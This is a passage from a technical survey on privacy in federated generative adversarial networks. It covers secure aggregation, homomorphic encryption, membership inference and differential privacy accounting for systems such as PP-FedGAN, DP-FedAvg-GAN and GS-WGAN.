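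The last step is correct, because further computation cannot weaken the guarantee. But the paper doesn't establish that the noisy discriminator is differentially private. It gives no noise scale and no values for the privacy parameters ε and δ, and it states the guarantee for the discriminator's weights instead of the client's records. A valid guarantee would need the following:

- **A limit on each record's influence.** The client has to clip each record's gradient, so that one record can change the release by at most a known amount, Δ.
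- **Noise matched to that limit.** Ghavamipour, Turkmen and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Synthetic Data Generation with Stronger Security Guarantees*, give the usual formula for Gaussian noise, σ² = 2 ln(1.25/δ) · Δ²/ε². For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ has to be 4.8 times Δ. The errors on a connection have no relation to Δ.
- **The right kind of randomness.** Rounding to the nearest allowed value always gives the same result, so it adds no randomness. Random rounding can also fail. If the allowed values are 0, 0.5 and 1, a weight of 0.49 becomes 0 or 0.5, and a weight of 0.51 becomes 0.5 or 1. If one record moved the weight from 0.49 to 0.51, an observer who received a 1 would know that the record was present.
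- **A total over all releases.** Under the simplest accounting, the ε of each release adds up, so 1,000 discriminators released at ε = 1 would cost 1,000.

Noise on the connection would also make PS-FedGAN's two copies of the generator diverge. The client could keep the copies equal by rounding its discriminator before either side uses it, but this would still not meet the conditions above.

### The same gap in UFed-GAN

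UFed-GAN clients send the server the loss and the gradient on a batch of only real data. Wijesinghe and colleagues test an eavesdropper who knows the generator's architecture but starts from different random weights. After 100 rounds on Fashion-MNIST, they compare the eavesdropper's images with those from the server's generator.

| Measure | Eavesdropper | Server |
|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 567 | 172 |
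| Inception Score (lowest possible is 1) | 1.01 | 3.15 |
| Structural similarity | 0.007 | 0.82 |

The eavesdropper's generator clearly failed, but anyone who intercepts both directions has the discriminator's parameters and the gradient, and could try gradient inversion without training a generator. Wijesinghe and colleagues measure leakage by how similar the generated images are to real ones, and by that measure a great deal leaks to the server.

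UFed-GAN is designed for weak devices such as cameras, and a single device's batch may show only one person. In that case an attacker doesn't need to recover every image. In *Exploring User-level Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for one face that would represent a batch of 30 photographs of the same person. They attacked the gradient of an untrained classifier and used a diffusion model trained on other faces to keep the result realistic. Software detected a face in every reconstruction, but gender was right in 71% of cases and race in only 29%.

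### Secure aggregation

Clients can hide every individual update, rather than one network, by using secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. The usual protocol relies on random masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 2 and 8 for one parameter, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits.

1. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. Clients 1 and 2 agree on 40, clients 1 and 3 on 17, and clients 2 and 3 on 88.
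2. In each pair, the client with the lower number adds the secret and the other subtracts it. Client 1 sends 5 + 40 + 17 = 62. Client 2 sends 2 − 40 + 88 = 50. Client 3 sends 8 − 17 − 88 = −97, which becomes 3.
3. The server adds 62 + 50 + 3 = 115 and keeps 15, which is 5 + 2 + 8.

In practice, each client converts its parameters to whole numbers before masking them and, for a weighted average, multiplies them by the size of its dataset. Each pair of clients generates its masks for millions of parameters from one short shared secret.

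If client 3 disconnects before sending its value, the other clients' masks no longer cancel. Each client therefore splits its secrets into shares beforehand and distributes them among the others, so that enough remaining clients can rebuild the missing masks. Each client also adds a private mask, because otherwise the server could falsely report that a client had disconnected, collect the shares and unmask the update that client had already sent.

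Secure aggregation works when the server needs only a sum, as in full sharing, generator-only sharing and the design by Ren and colleagues, in which the server averages discriminators. UA-GAN could use it too, because every client scores the same samples and the server could work from the sums of the weighted odds and their gradients. MD-GAN could use it only if every client scored the same samples, but Hardy and colleagues got better results when clients scored different ones. Both adaptations are inferred from the formulas, not from tests. PS-FedGAN, UFed-GAN and HuSCF-GAN can't use secure aggregation for their main messages, because their servers process each client's message separately.

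The sum of the clients' updates still contains information about their data. If each client takes one training step, the sum is the gradient on all their batches together. FedLeak failed against the summed updates of three clients, so summing helps, but a better attack might succeed.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Ghavamipour and colleagues use a scheme called CKKS in their federated GAN, PP-FedGAN. A CKKS ciphertext is a pair (c₀, c₁) that satisfies

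c₀ + c₁ · s = m + e

where s is the secret key, m is the message and e is a small random error. The real scheme uses polynomials, but single numbers show the idea. Let s = 7, keep only the last four digits, and multiply each message by 100 so that the error hardly matters. One client encrypts 5 as (1863, 1234), because 1863 + 1234 · 7 leaves 501. Another encrypts 2 as (9937, 4323), which leaves 198. The server adds the pairs and gets (1800, 5557). Anyone with the key computes 1800 + 5557 · 7, which leaves 699, and divides by 100 to get 6.99, close to the true sum of 7.

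PP-FedGAN uses this as follows.

1. A separate key server creates a public key, which encrypts, and a secret key, which decrypts. It gives both to every client and only the public key to the aggregation server.
2. The aggregation server sends every client the starting generator and discriminator, unencrypted.
3. Each client trains both networks, adding noise to the discriminator's gradients for differential privacy. It then encrypts both networks layer by layer and uploads them.
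4. Once enough updates have arrived, the server averages the ciphertexts and sends the result to the clients.
5. The clients decrypt the average and continue training.

The server sees the networks' architecture, their starting weights, the size and timing of each message, and which clients took part. Unlike a server that uses secure aggregation, it never sees the average.

Ghavamipour and colleagues run no attacks but offer two theorems, one on differential privacy against curious clients and one on the server. The server theorem relies on the security of CKKS, meaning that ciphertexts alone reveal nothing useful to a party with limited computing power. It also assumes that the server doesn't collude with any client. Every client has the same secret key, so one dishonest or hacked client could help the server decrypt everyone's updates. In multiparty schemes such as the one in *Secure Aggregation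 in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), no client holds the whole key, so clients have to decrypt together.

CKKS is also vulnerable if the server obtains an exact decrypted result. In the example, a server that has the pair (1800, 5557) and obtains the output 699 can solve 1800 + 5557 · s = 699 (keeping the last four digits) to get s = 7. This could happen if clients publish the final averaged generator exactly as they decrypted it. Adding a little noise after decryption prevents this, but PP-FedGAN's published protocol has no such step.

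#### What it costs

Ghavamipour and colleagues measured run times with four clients that shared one GPU.

| Protection | Client time per round | Server time per round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 s | Not listed | 261 s |
| Encryption | 36 s | 115 s | 1,531 s |
| Differential privacy | 78 s | Not listed | 784 s |
| Both | 89 s | 115 s | 2,096 s |

Encryption made training about six times slower, and most of the added time was spent on the server. The abstract gives 115 seconds for the entire training run, but the ten-round totals only make sense if that figure is per round. With both protections, going from 3 to 10 clients raised the total time from 43 to 131 minutes.

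Encryption reportedly increased the discriminator's size from 0.432 MB to 708.34 MB and the generator's from 1.2 MB to 708.79 MB. Each client would then exchange about 28 GB over ten rounds, compared with 33 MB without encryption. The encrypted transfer would take more than six hours on the 10-megabit link used in earlier examples.

These sizes are probably not typical of CKKS. The generator has almost three times as many parameters as the discriminator, yet the encrypted files are nearly the same size. This suggests that most of each file is fixed overhead, such as key material. With the published settings, one ciphertext can hold 4,096 numbers and takes less than 0.4 MB, so both networks should fit in under 50 MB. That would still be up to about 30 times the unencrypted size.

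*AnalogFed* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a federated system that designs analog circuits with a transformer instead of a GAN, gives a second estimate. Its traffic per round rises about fivefold, from 2.03 GB without encryption to 10.36 GB with full encryption. The ratio is more useful than the absolute figures, because the model's 11.8 million parameters take up only about 47 MB and the paper doesn't explain how they become 2 GB of traffic.

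#### Encrypting only part of the training

AnalogFed reduces the overhead by encrypting only the early rounds, when gradients are largest. Clients stop encrypting once the loss has fallen by less than 20% for five epochs in a row, usually after about 600 rounds. Training took 48.5 hours, compared with 8 hours without encryption and 184 hours with FedML-HE, an earlier method that encrypts 30% of the parameters throughout. Li and colleagues describe the protection as comparable to FedML-HE's but give no attack scores for either method.

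After round 600, the server receives plain updates computed from the same private circuits. This could be a serious weakness in a GAN, because the discriminator's gradients may stay large until the end of training, and FedLeak worked on classifiers late in training.

Other schemes, such as *HADES* (2026), encrypt a selected part of what clients send. In PP-FedGAN, the discriminator has 26% of the parameters, so encrypting it alone would save about three quarters of the encryption work. But the server would still receive each client's generator unencrypted and could use it to imitate that client's data. Keeping the discriminator on the client and encrypting the generator would protect both networks from the server, though it means encrypting the larger of the two.

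#### New results on lattice cryptography

CKKS is secure only if the mathematical problem Ring-LWE is hard to solve. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of this problem faster than earlier ones. It reported no improvement in attacks with ordinary computers. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the cryptographers' group CIRG, found the quantum attack far from practical against current US encryption standards.

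The new algorithm's advantage increases with the degree of the polynomials. The standards use degrees of 256 to 1,024, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), while PP-FedGAN uses 8,192. Neither source assesses homomorphic encryption at such settings, so neither gives evidence that anyone could break it. The question still matters for medical data, because an attacker could store ciphertexts today and decrypt them decades later. Secure aggregation has a similar problem if its clients agree on their masks with elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break.

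### What encryption leaves exposed

#### Small or changing groups

Summing the clients' updates hides each update only among the others. With two clients, each can subtract its own update from the sum to recover the other's, and with three, two that collude can recover the third's.

Information can also leak when the group of participating clients changes between rounds. Suppose hospitals A, B and C take part in one round and only A and B in the next. If A's and B's updates hardly change, the difference between the two rounds' sums is close to C's update. *HE-OFT* (2026), which fine-tunes models under homomorphic encryption, cites work on leakage over many rounds and on inferring properties of one client's data despite secure aggregation.

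#### A server that isolates one client

A malicious server can defeat secure aggregation without breaking its cryptography. It sends the target client the real discriminator and sends everyone else one whose weights make their gradients zero, so the sum is the target's update alone. This is simplest with ReLU networks, where a large negative bias switches a neuron off, whereas LeakyReLU would let small gradients through. Before training, clients can detect this by comparing fingerprints of the models they received.

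The server could also create fake clients and place one real client in a group with them. Because it knows the fake updates, it can subtract them from the group's total to recover the real client's update. This is easier to rule out among hospitals that know each other than among millions of phones.

In PP-FedGAN, the server can't read any result, so isolating a client doesn't directly help the server. But it could send one client's ciphertext to the other clients and present it as the average. They would then decrypt that client's complete generator and discriminator, with only the differential privacy noise protecting its records.

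#### Poisoned updates

Encryption also hides attacks by clients. A server that sees individual updates can look for unusual ones, such as those from a client trying to plant a trigger patch in the generated images. With secure aggregation or homomorphic encryption, the server can't inspect individual updates. Ghavamipour and colleagues leave the problem of clients that send false updates to future work.

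Clients could instead prove that an update is within a size limit without revealing it, as in RoFL, a 2023 system cited in *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (2025). This restricts how far one client can move the average, but a small poisoned update can still pass.

#### The finished model

Neither technique protects the finished model, so anyone who receives it can attack it. Li and colleagues ran seven membership inference attacks, which try to decide whether a given record was in the training data, on their circuit generator. The attacks scored between 0.79 and 0.84, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Encrypting the updates would not lower these scores, because the attacks use only the finished model's outputs.

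Reducing this leakage requires changing what the model learns, for example by adding noise during training. Clients can combine this noise with secure aggregation. In the distributed discrete Gaussian mechanism, which *ERIS* (2026) cites, each client adds a little noise before masking its update, and the summed noise is large enough to provide differential privacy.

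## What does the finished generator reveal, and what does differential privacy guarantee?

The finished generator can reveal training data even if encryption hid every message sent during training. Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues note in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* that generative networks tend to memorise unique training examples. Unusual records are therefore probably the most exposed.

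In membership inference, an attacker who already has someone's record tries to determine whether the model trained on it. Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro give the example of a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease. An attacker who learns that a patient's record was in the training data could conclude that the patient has the disease or is at risk of it.

### Membership inference against GANs

The first membership inference attack on GANs was LOGAN, which Hayes, Melis and colleagues published in 2019. *Fingerprint Membership and Identity Inference Against Generative Adversarial Networks* (2024) describes its two versions. An attacker who has the discriminator runs a record through it and treats a high "real" score as a sign that the record was in the training data, because a discriminator tends to score its own training records higher than other real ones. An attacker who has only synthetic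 samples trains a new GAN to imitate them and uses that GAN's discriminator instead.

Other attacks don't use a discriminator. The survey *Inference Attacks* (2024) describes one that draws many samples from the generator and estimates how likely it is to produce something close to the record being tested. Some records are easy to imitate whether or not the generator trained on them, so a later attack also trains a reference GAN on related but separate data for comparison. If the closest synthetic image to a typical knee scan is at distance 2 for both GANs, that is no evidence that the scan was in the training data. If the closest image to an unusual scan is at distance 5 for the target GAN and 9 for the reference, the unusual scan probably was in the training data, even though its closest match is further away than the typical scan's. *GAN-Leaks* (2019) set out a taxonomy of such attacks.

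Federated training can give the attacker the discriminator. *A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (2023) warns that clients who share discriminators enable the first version of the attack. Every client can therefore attempt it under full sharing, and so can an MD-GAN client after a discriminator swap. In *Private Data Synthesis from Decentralized Non-IID Data*, Saleem and Fan consider the case where each party trains its own GAN. Their attacker scores a record with every party's discriminator and keeps the highest score, since the discriminator trained on that record should score it highest.

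*VFLGAN* (2024) uses a slower but more careful test for a federated GAN whose clients hold different columns of data about the same people. The attacker trains many copies of the whole system on the full dataset and an equal number on the dataset without the target record. A classifier then learns to tell from a copy's output which group it belongs to. This is too much work for most real attackers, but it's a good audit because it directly measures how much one record changes the result.

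An attacker may also target a person rather than a particular record. *Fingerprint Membership and Identity Inference* notes that some attacks can infer whether the person in a photo was in the training set. A defence that hides each photo separately may therefore fail to hide the person.

These attacks vary widely in success. Attacks on the circuit generator AnalogFed scored about 0.8, where 0.5 is random guessing. *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026) samples synthetic images from noisy, aggregated statistics instead of training a GAN, and an attack on its method scored 0.501. That score is an average over many records, so a few could still be exposed.

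### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy (DP) limits what such a test can find. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(X) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ O] + δ

Under differential privacy, training with or without any one record must give any result with nearly the same probability. The parameter ε sets how far the probabilities may differ, and δ is a small allowance for cases where they differ by more. Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro recommend setting δ below one divided by the number of records.

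If an attacker thinks there is an even chance that a record was in the training data, then, ignoring δ, seeing the generator can shift those odds from 1:1 to at most e^ε:1. The attacker can therefore be at most 73% sure at ε = 1 and 92% sure at ε = 2.38. At ε = 10 the limit is 99.995%, so the guarantee no longer rules out a successful attack, though the model may still resist every known one.

The meaning of "differ in one record" determines what the guarantee protects. Record-level DP compares datasets that differ in one photo or scan. Client-level DP, which many papers call user-level, compares federations with and without one client's entire data. Record-level DP can also give a client some protection, but this weakens quickly as the client's number of records grows. *Differential Privacy* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2025) cites a lemma that gives a group of k records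 a joint ε of kε. If a phone holds 30 photos of its owner and each has ε = 0.1, the owner has ε = 3, and δ grows about 180-fold.

Client-level DP suits phones because each client is one person. Hospital patients mostly need protection as individuals, so record-level DP fits hospitals better, provided that each patient contributes one record or the hospital treats all of a patient's scans as one record.

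### Clipping, noise and the path to the generator

Most private training methods first limit how much one record or client can change a message, then add enough random noise to hide a change of that size. To set the limit, the client clips any gradient longer than a bound C, scaling it down to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation proportional to C.

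In DP-SGD, the standard record-level method, a client clips the gradient of each record in a batch, averages the clipped gradients, adds noise and takes a training step. It clips before averaging because one extreme record could otherwise dominate the average.

Any computation on a differentially private output is also differentially private, provided that it doesn't use the original data again. This post-processing rule suits GANs well because noise added anywhere on the path from the real data through the discriminator to the generator gives the generator's later training and all its samples the same guarantee.

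The rule doesn't cover a generator that takes real scans as input, because the scans create a second path from the private data to the output. Labels can create one too. Chen and colleagues avoid this by giving their synthetic images random labels, which don't depend on the training data. They note that an earlier private GAN had to assume that its labels weren't sensitive.

DP-FedAvg-GAN adds privacy noise to the discriminator's update, while GS-WGAN adds it to the error feedback, the gradient sent to the generator that indicates how each synthetic sample should change.

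### DP-FedAvg-GAN: noise on the discriminator

Augenstein and colleagues designed DP-FedAvg-GAN for phones and for client-level privacy. The server keeps the generator and the shared discriminator. A round has six steps:

1. The server picks m of the N clients at random and sends them both networks.
2. Each client trains the discriminator on batches of its own data and equally large batches of synthetic samples from the generator, which stays fixed.
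3. The client computes the total change in the discriminator's parameters. If its length exceeds a bound S, the client scales it down to S. It then uploads the result.
4. The server averages the m changes, adds Gaussian noise to every parameter, and updates the discriminator.
5. The server trains the generator against the noisy discriminator. This step uses no real data and needs no clipping or noise.
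6. A program called a privacy accountant adds the round's cost to the running total.

The noise has a standard deviation of

σ = z · S / m

where z is the noise multiplier. One client can shift the average by at most S/m, so z is the ratio of the noise to the largest effect that any client can have. Augenstein and colleagues note that acceptable guarantees usually need z to be at least 1.

#### Debugging data that nobody may look at

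Augenstein and colleagues wanted synthetic data for debugging. When a model goes wrong, engineers normally look at examples of its input, but they can't do this when the data stay on people's phones. A private generator can produce synthetic examples for them to inspect instead.

Augenstein and colleagues simulated a banking app that reads handwriting on cheques. In their scenario, a faulty update inverts the images on half of all phones, so that black becomes white, and the app starts misreading them. The engineers see users correcting the app more often but don't know why. Using handwriting from 3,400 people, the researchers trained one GAN on users whose handwriting the app read well and another on users whose handwriting it read badly, with ten users per round for 1,000 rounds. The second GAN's samples were crude, but they included inverted characters, which was enough to expose the fault.

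In a second test, a fault joined the first two words of some sentences in a text model. The generators were recurrent language models, which produce text one piece at a time, instead of GANs. With the fault in 10% of sentences, the most common "unknown words" the generator produced were "i have" and "i am", which pointed to the cause. This training used about 342,000 users, with 5,000 per round, and reached ε = 9.22.

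The GAN simulation itself offered no meaningful privacy. Augenstein and colleagues calculated what the same training would guarantee if it drew on an app with 2 million users, with 1,000 per round instead of 10:

| Users the GAN trains on | Simulated users | Simulated ε | Users at full scale | Calculated ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read well, fault present | 425 | 9.99 million | 250,000 | 2.38 |
| Read badly, fault present | 2,125 | 9.99 million | 1,250,000 | 1.48 |
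| Either group, fault repaired | 850 | 9.99 million | 500,000 | 1.79 |

Sample quality should carry over to the full-scale version, because the discriminator receives the same amount of noise. With a clipping bound of 0.1, the simulation used z = 0.01 and m = 10 clients, which gives σ = 0.01 · 0.1/10 = 0.0001. The full-scale version uses z = 1 and m = 1,000 clients, which gives σ = 1 · 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001. The argument is sound, but it is still a projection, since the experiment never trained a GAN on a million people.

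#### Variants for skewed data and for few clients

Saleem and Fan's DP-FedProx GAN adapts this algorithm to clients with non-IID data. It adds a penalty of (μ/2)‖θ − θ_t‖² to each client's loss, where θ is the client's discriminator and θ_t is the one the server sent, to keep the clients' discriminators from drifting apart between rounds. The default setting has ε = 64.11, compared with 4.01 when each party trains alone with DP and shares only synthetic samples. These values aren't directly comparable, because the lower one is for protecting single records and the federated one is for protecting all of a party's data.

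Xin, Yang and colleagues (*Private FL-GAN*, 2020) avoid averaging by training clients one after another. Each client adds noise during its training before the next one continues. Training then accesses the data less often, so each client makes fewer noisy releases. They tested the method with up to about 20 clients on handwritten digits and celebrity faces.

### GS-WGAN: noise on the error feedback

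Chen and colleagues start from the observation that only the generator needs to be private if nobody ever releases the discriminator. Clients can then train their discriminators without noise and protect only the feedback. In the federated version:

1. Each client trains a generator and a discriminator of its own on its own data for 2,000 steps. The temporary generator never leaves the client.
2. The server picks one client at random and sends it a batch of synthetic samples.
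3. The client trains its discriminator on these samples and its real data. The server and the client repeat this several times with new samples.
4. The client computes the error feedback for each synthetic sample, clips it to length 1 and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.07 to every number in it.
5. The client sends the noisy feedback to the server.
6. The server combines the feedback with the generator's own gradient and updates the generator.

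The first step uses private data without adding noise, but it causes no privacy loss because the pre-trained discriminator's only output is feedback that the client later clips and makes noisy.

#### Why the bound is 1

Choosing a clipping bound is usually difficult. Chen and colleagues trained a GAN with a standard loss and measured gradients whose lengths varied widely and averaged about 12. A typical bound of 4 would shrink many of these gradients to a third of their length or less, while a higher bound would need proportionally more noise for the same privacy guarantee.

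The Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty removes most of this problem. The generator's loss is −D(G(z)), so the feedback is −∇D, the negative gradient of the critic's score. The penalty keeps the length of this gradient close to 1, so clipping at 1 changes little.

A one-neuron critic with weights (0.5, −0.2) returns the gradient (−0.5, 0.2) for every sample. The gradient's length is 0.54, so clipping doesn't change it, but the added noise has a standard deviation of 1.07, much larger than either component. The generator can learn the right direction only by averaging over many samples and steps.

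Clipping also makes the guarantee apply to the whole client. However much a client's data change, each feedback vector has a length of at most 1, so it can change by at most 2, which happens when it flips to point the opposite way. By the usual formula for Gaussian noise, one noisy vector then has a privacy loss of 2λ/σ² in Rényi differential privacy, a form of DP in which privacy losses add up and λ is a parameter chosen in the analysis. A batch of B samples has B times the privacy loss, so larger batches, which usually make training more stable, also weaken the privacy.

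#### Quality at ε = 10

Chen and colleagues first tested GS-WGAN on one central dataset, divided into 1,000 parts of 60 images, with a discriminator for each part. Accuracy in the table is the share of real images that a convolutional classifier labels correctly after training only on synthetic ones. All the private methods use ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵. "Noise on the discriminator" refers to a GAN trained with DP-SGD.

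| Training images | MNIST FID | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST FID | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.5 | 0.91 |
| GAN without privacy | Not listed | 0.84 | Not listed | 0.73 |
| GS-WGAN | 61 | 0.80 | 131 | 0.65 |
| Noise on the discriminator | 179 | 0.63 | 244 | 0.46 |

Protecting the feedback worked much better than protecting the discriminator. On MNIST, switching from real images to those of an ordinary GAN lowered accuracy by 15 points, and making the GAN private lowered it by only another 4. On Fashion-MNIST, the losses were 18 and 8 points.

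These are small, simple images. The feedback on a 28 × 28 image has 784 numbers, while the feedback on a 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608. Clipping limits the feedback to a total length of 1 at either size, but noise is added to every number, so larger images should be much harder to train on. The experiments didn't test this.

### Comparing the two on federated data

Chen and colleagues repeated the handwriting test with both algorithms, using 866 users for the GAN that measured sample quality. Schram, Wang and Liang (2022) later tried to reproduce both results in *Using Autoencoders on Differentially Private Federated Learning GANs*.

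| | DP-FedAvg-GAN | GS-WGAN |
|---|---|---|
| FID | About 200 | 61 |
| ε | 9.99 million | 599 |
| Traffic per generator update | 39 MB | 0.15 MB |
| Client sends | Clipped discriminator update | Clipped, noisy feedback |
| Who adds the noise | Server | Client |
| Can anyone release the discriminator? | Yes, after the noise | No |

GS-WGAN looks better on every measure, but the evidence for it is weaker. Schram and colleagues roughly reproduced the published results for DP-FedAvg-GAN but couldn't check GS-WGAN because its public code lacked the federated version. The federated experiment's ε of 599 is also puzzling, because the central experiment reached ε = 10 with the same noise scale. The federated experiment ran for 30,000 steps instead of 20,000 and used 866 clients instead of 1,000 parts, but these changes don't seem enough to explain a sixtyfold difference.

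Both values of ε are far too large for a formal guarantee. But Chen and colleagues found that DP-FedAvg-GAN failed to train once the noise multiplier exceeded 0.1, while GS-WGAN still trained with a multiplier ten times as large. GS-WGAN should therefore need fewer clients to reach a useful ε.

Schram and colleagues also tried to improve DP-FedAvg-GAN's images by removing noise with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. This is post-processing of private output, so it shouldn't weaken the privacy guarantee. But they had trained the autoencoder for one level of noise, and it left a grey film over the images. The FID rose from about 200 to about 2,500, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 60% to 18%.

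#### Whom the clients have to trust

A DP-FedAvg-GAN client has to trust the server to keep its update secret and to add the noise. The server receives the update before adding noise, and clipping doesn't protect it, because clipping leaves the gradient's direction unchanged and gradient inversion can work from direction alone. The differential privacy guarantee limits what the other clients, and anyone who later receives the models, can learn. Secure aggregation reduces the trust required, especially if the clients add the noise themselves.

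A GS-WGAN client adds the noise before anything leaves the device, so it doesn't have to trust the server. This holds even if a dishonest server sends carefully chosen samples, because the client clips and noises its feedback on every sample in the same way. The guarantee would fail if clients swapped discriminators, as they do in MD-GAN.

The guarantee against the server is weaker than the published ε suggests. Chen and colleagues compute ε with an accountant that lowers it because clients are chosen at random, and a client that takes no part in a step reveals nothing in it. This reduction holds only against people who don't know which client took part, and the server chooses the client. With σ = 1.07, a single feedback vector from a known client has ε = 10.7 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Each of the 866 clients takes part about 35 times in 30,000 steps, and if each batch had 32 samples, the total ε would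 exceed 2,000. In the published procedure, the client also returns feedback after every discriminator step, although the server uses only the last batch, so a careful client would withhold the rest.

### Why few clients or many rounds need more noise

Suppose that every client takes part in every round, as in most hospital federations, and that each round adds noise with multiplier z. In Rényi accounting, T rounds cost

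ε = T · λ/(2z²) + ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1)

for any λ above 1. Choosing the λ that gives the smallest total leads to

ε = T/(2z²) + √(2T · ln(1/δ))/z

For 1,000 releases at ε = 1, the formula gives a total ε of about 53, compared with 1,000 from adding up each round's ε.

For a target of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, z is about 2.5 · √T, so 100 rounds need ten times as much noise as one round. The server adds noise of z · S/m to the average of m clients' updates, so the noise shrinks as more clients join. The table shows the noise on each parameter as a multiple of S, the maximum length allowed for a client's entire update.

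| Clients | 1 round | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | 8.3 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0.079 |

With three hospitals and 100 rounds, the noise on each parameter would be about eight times as large as the longest update any hospital could send, which is too much for any GAN to learn from. With 1,000 clients, the noise would be 333 times smaller.

Selecting clients at random lowers ε even more. The full-scale DP-FedAvg-GAN calculation sets z to 1 and runs for 1,000 rounds. If every client took part in every round, ε would be about 685. Selecting 1,000 of 250,000 clients at random in each round reduces it to 2.38. Three hospitals can't get a reduction this large, because even if only one trained in each round, each would still take part in a third of the rounds.

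Small federations therefore have to settle for record-level privacy, which hides a patient among the hospital's other patients rather than a hospital among two others. Ghavamipour and colleagues use this approach in PP-FedGAN. Record-level privacy also takes more computing time, because it requires computing and clipping a separate gradient for every record.

### Recent variants

#### Uploading once

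A client that uploads only once, as in *OFPP-GAN*, exposes one message instead of many, but the privacy accounting must still include every noisy local step, because each one uses the client's data. OFPP-GAN also contributes a way to set the clipping and noise from the client's gradients. The clipping bound is the median length of the current gradients. Each parameter gets at least a fixed minimum of noise, and more when its gradient is large relative to its recent average.

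On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, OFPP-GAN had better image scores than earlier private GANs at the same privacy budget, and its classification accuracy was close to that of an ordinary GAN. Adding clients worsens OFPP-GAN's results but improves DP-FedAvg-GAN's, probably because OFPP-GAN's clients train alone, so more clients mean more separate generators to average.

OFPP-GAN's privacy proof has two weaknesses. It treats the noise level and clipping bound as fixed, but the algorithm computes both from private data, so their values can leak information about that data. It also assumes that one record can change the result by at most 2C divided by the number of records. That would be true if clients clipped each record's gradient, but the published algorithm clips the batch average, which one record can change by up to 2C. The good image scores may therefore have been achieved with weaker privacy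 than the stated ε.

#### Phones and other small devices

Han, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Fed-GAN*, address cross-device federations, whose devices might leak a generator they received. They restrict the devices' access to the generator and use each client's knowledge to select the better synthetic images. The guarantee is

ε = 2kJλ/σ² + log(1/δ)/(λ − 1)

which has the same form as the one for GS-WGAN, with kJ in place of the number of steps times the batch size. Han and colleagues also report high resistance to adversaries when these make up 10% to 70% of the clients. That concerns a different threat from membership inference, and DP alone wouldn't provide it.

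#### Noise on fewer numbers

*Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation*, the 2026 system in which membership inference scored 0.501, adds noise to vectors of 128 numbers instead of to model parameters. For the same total signal, the total noise is then far smaller than in a discriminator with a million parameters. GS-WGAN benefits in the same way on small images. Methods without a GAN can reduce the total noise further because they can choose how compact their private statistics are.

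### Does the noise stop gradient inversion?

In principle, differential privacy should prevent reconstruction, since an attacker who reconstructs a record learns much more than it allows. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested this by attacking the gradient of one image in a small classifier for handwritten digits. They chose starting weights that made the search stable, which favours the attacker.

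Without protection, the search recovered the digit, with a structural similarity near 1. With DP-SGD at ε = 8, the result was indistinguishable from noise. That level of ε stopped this reconstruction even though its theoretical bound permits near-certain membership inference. This was a basic attack on tiny images, and FedLeak or an attack that uses a trained generator might do better.

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also tested a method that is claimed to provide DP by adding a penalty to the loss, κ · Σθ²x², where θ is the parameters and x the inputs. The attack worked as well against this method as against no protection. They interpret this as a gap between a formal guarantee and practical protection. A simpler reading is that the guarantee doesn't exist, because the penalty contains no random term and a fixed function of the data can't hide which data went in.

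The same study measured what DP-SGD costs on a harder task, telling photographs of hot dogs from other food:

| Classifier | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained from scratch | 0.584 | 0.562 | 0.588 |
| ResNet50, pretrained | 0.886 | 0.844 | 0.866 |
| DINOv2, pretrained | 0.972 | 0.964 | 0.968 |

The pretrained networks learned only a final layer on the private photographs, and the strongest lost less than one percentage point of accuracy at ε = 8. Public pretraining might also help private GANs, because a discriminator that already recognises edges and textures has less to learn from noisy updates.

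### What differential privacy doesn't hide

DP limits what an attacker can learn from one person's participation, but not what they can learn about a group, since group patterns would come out almost the same without any one member. The debugging experiment depends on this, because the private GAN was supposed to reveal that the handwriting on half the phones was inverted, a fact about the users' data that nobody had seen. A GAN could also reveal that people in one region use a certain slang word, or that patients with some type of scan tend to have a certain disease. The second conclusion would apply to any patient with that type of scan, whether or not they took part.

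Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro call attacks that look for such facts property inference. Record-level DP gives a hospital little protection against them. In the brain-scan federation of Shaji and colleagues, Alzheimer's disease was far more common in one site's scans than in another's. Noise that hides each patient would leave such a large difference visible to anyone who could see both sites' updates. Client-level DP would hide the difference, but it would add too much noise with so few sites.

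Augenstein and colleagues point out that the total privacy loss should count every model trained on the same data. They suggest continually training GANs for debugging, and each new one adds to the same users' ε. Trial runs to find good settings also use up the privacy budget.

Client-level DP also works against one of the main reasons to train a federated GAN. Under a strict guarantee, removing any one hospital from training can barely change the probability of getting a particular generator, so the finished generator can't reliably produce scans of a disease that only one hospital treats.
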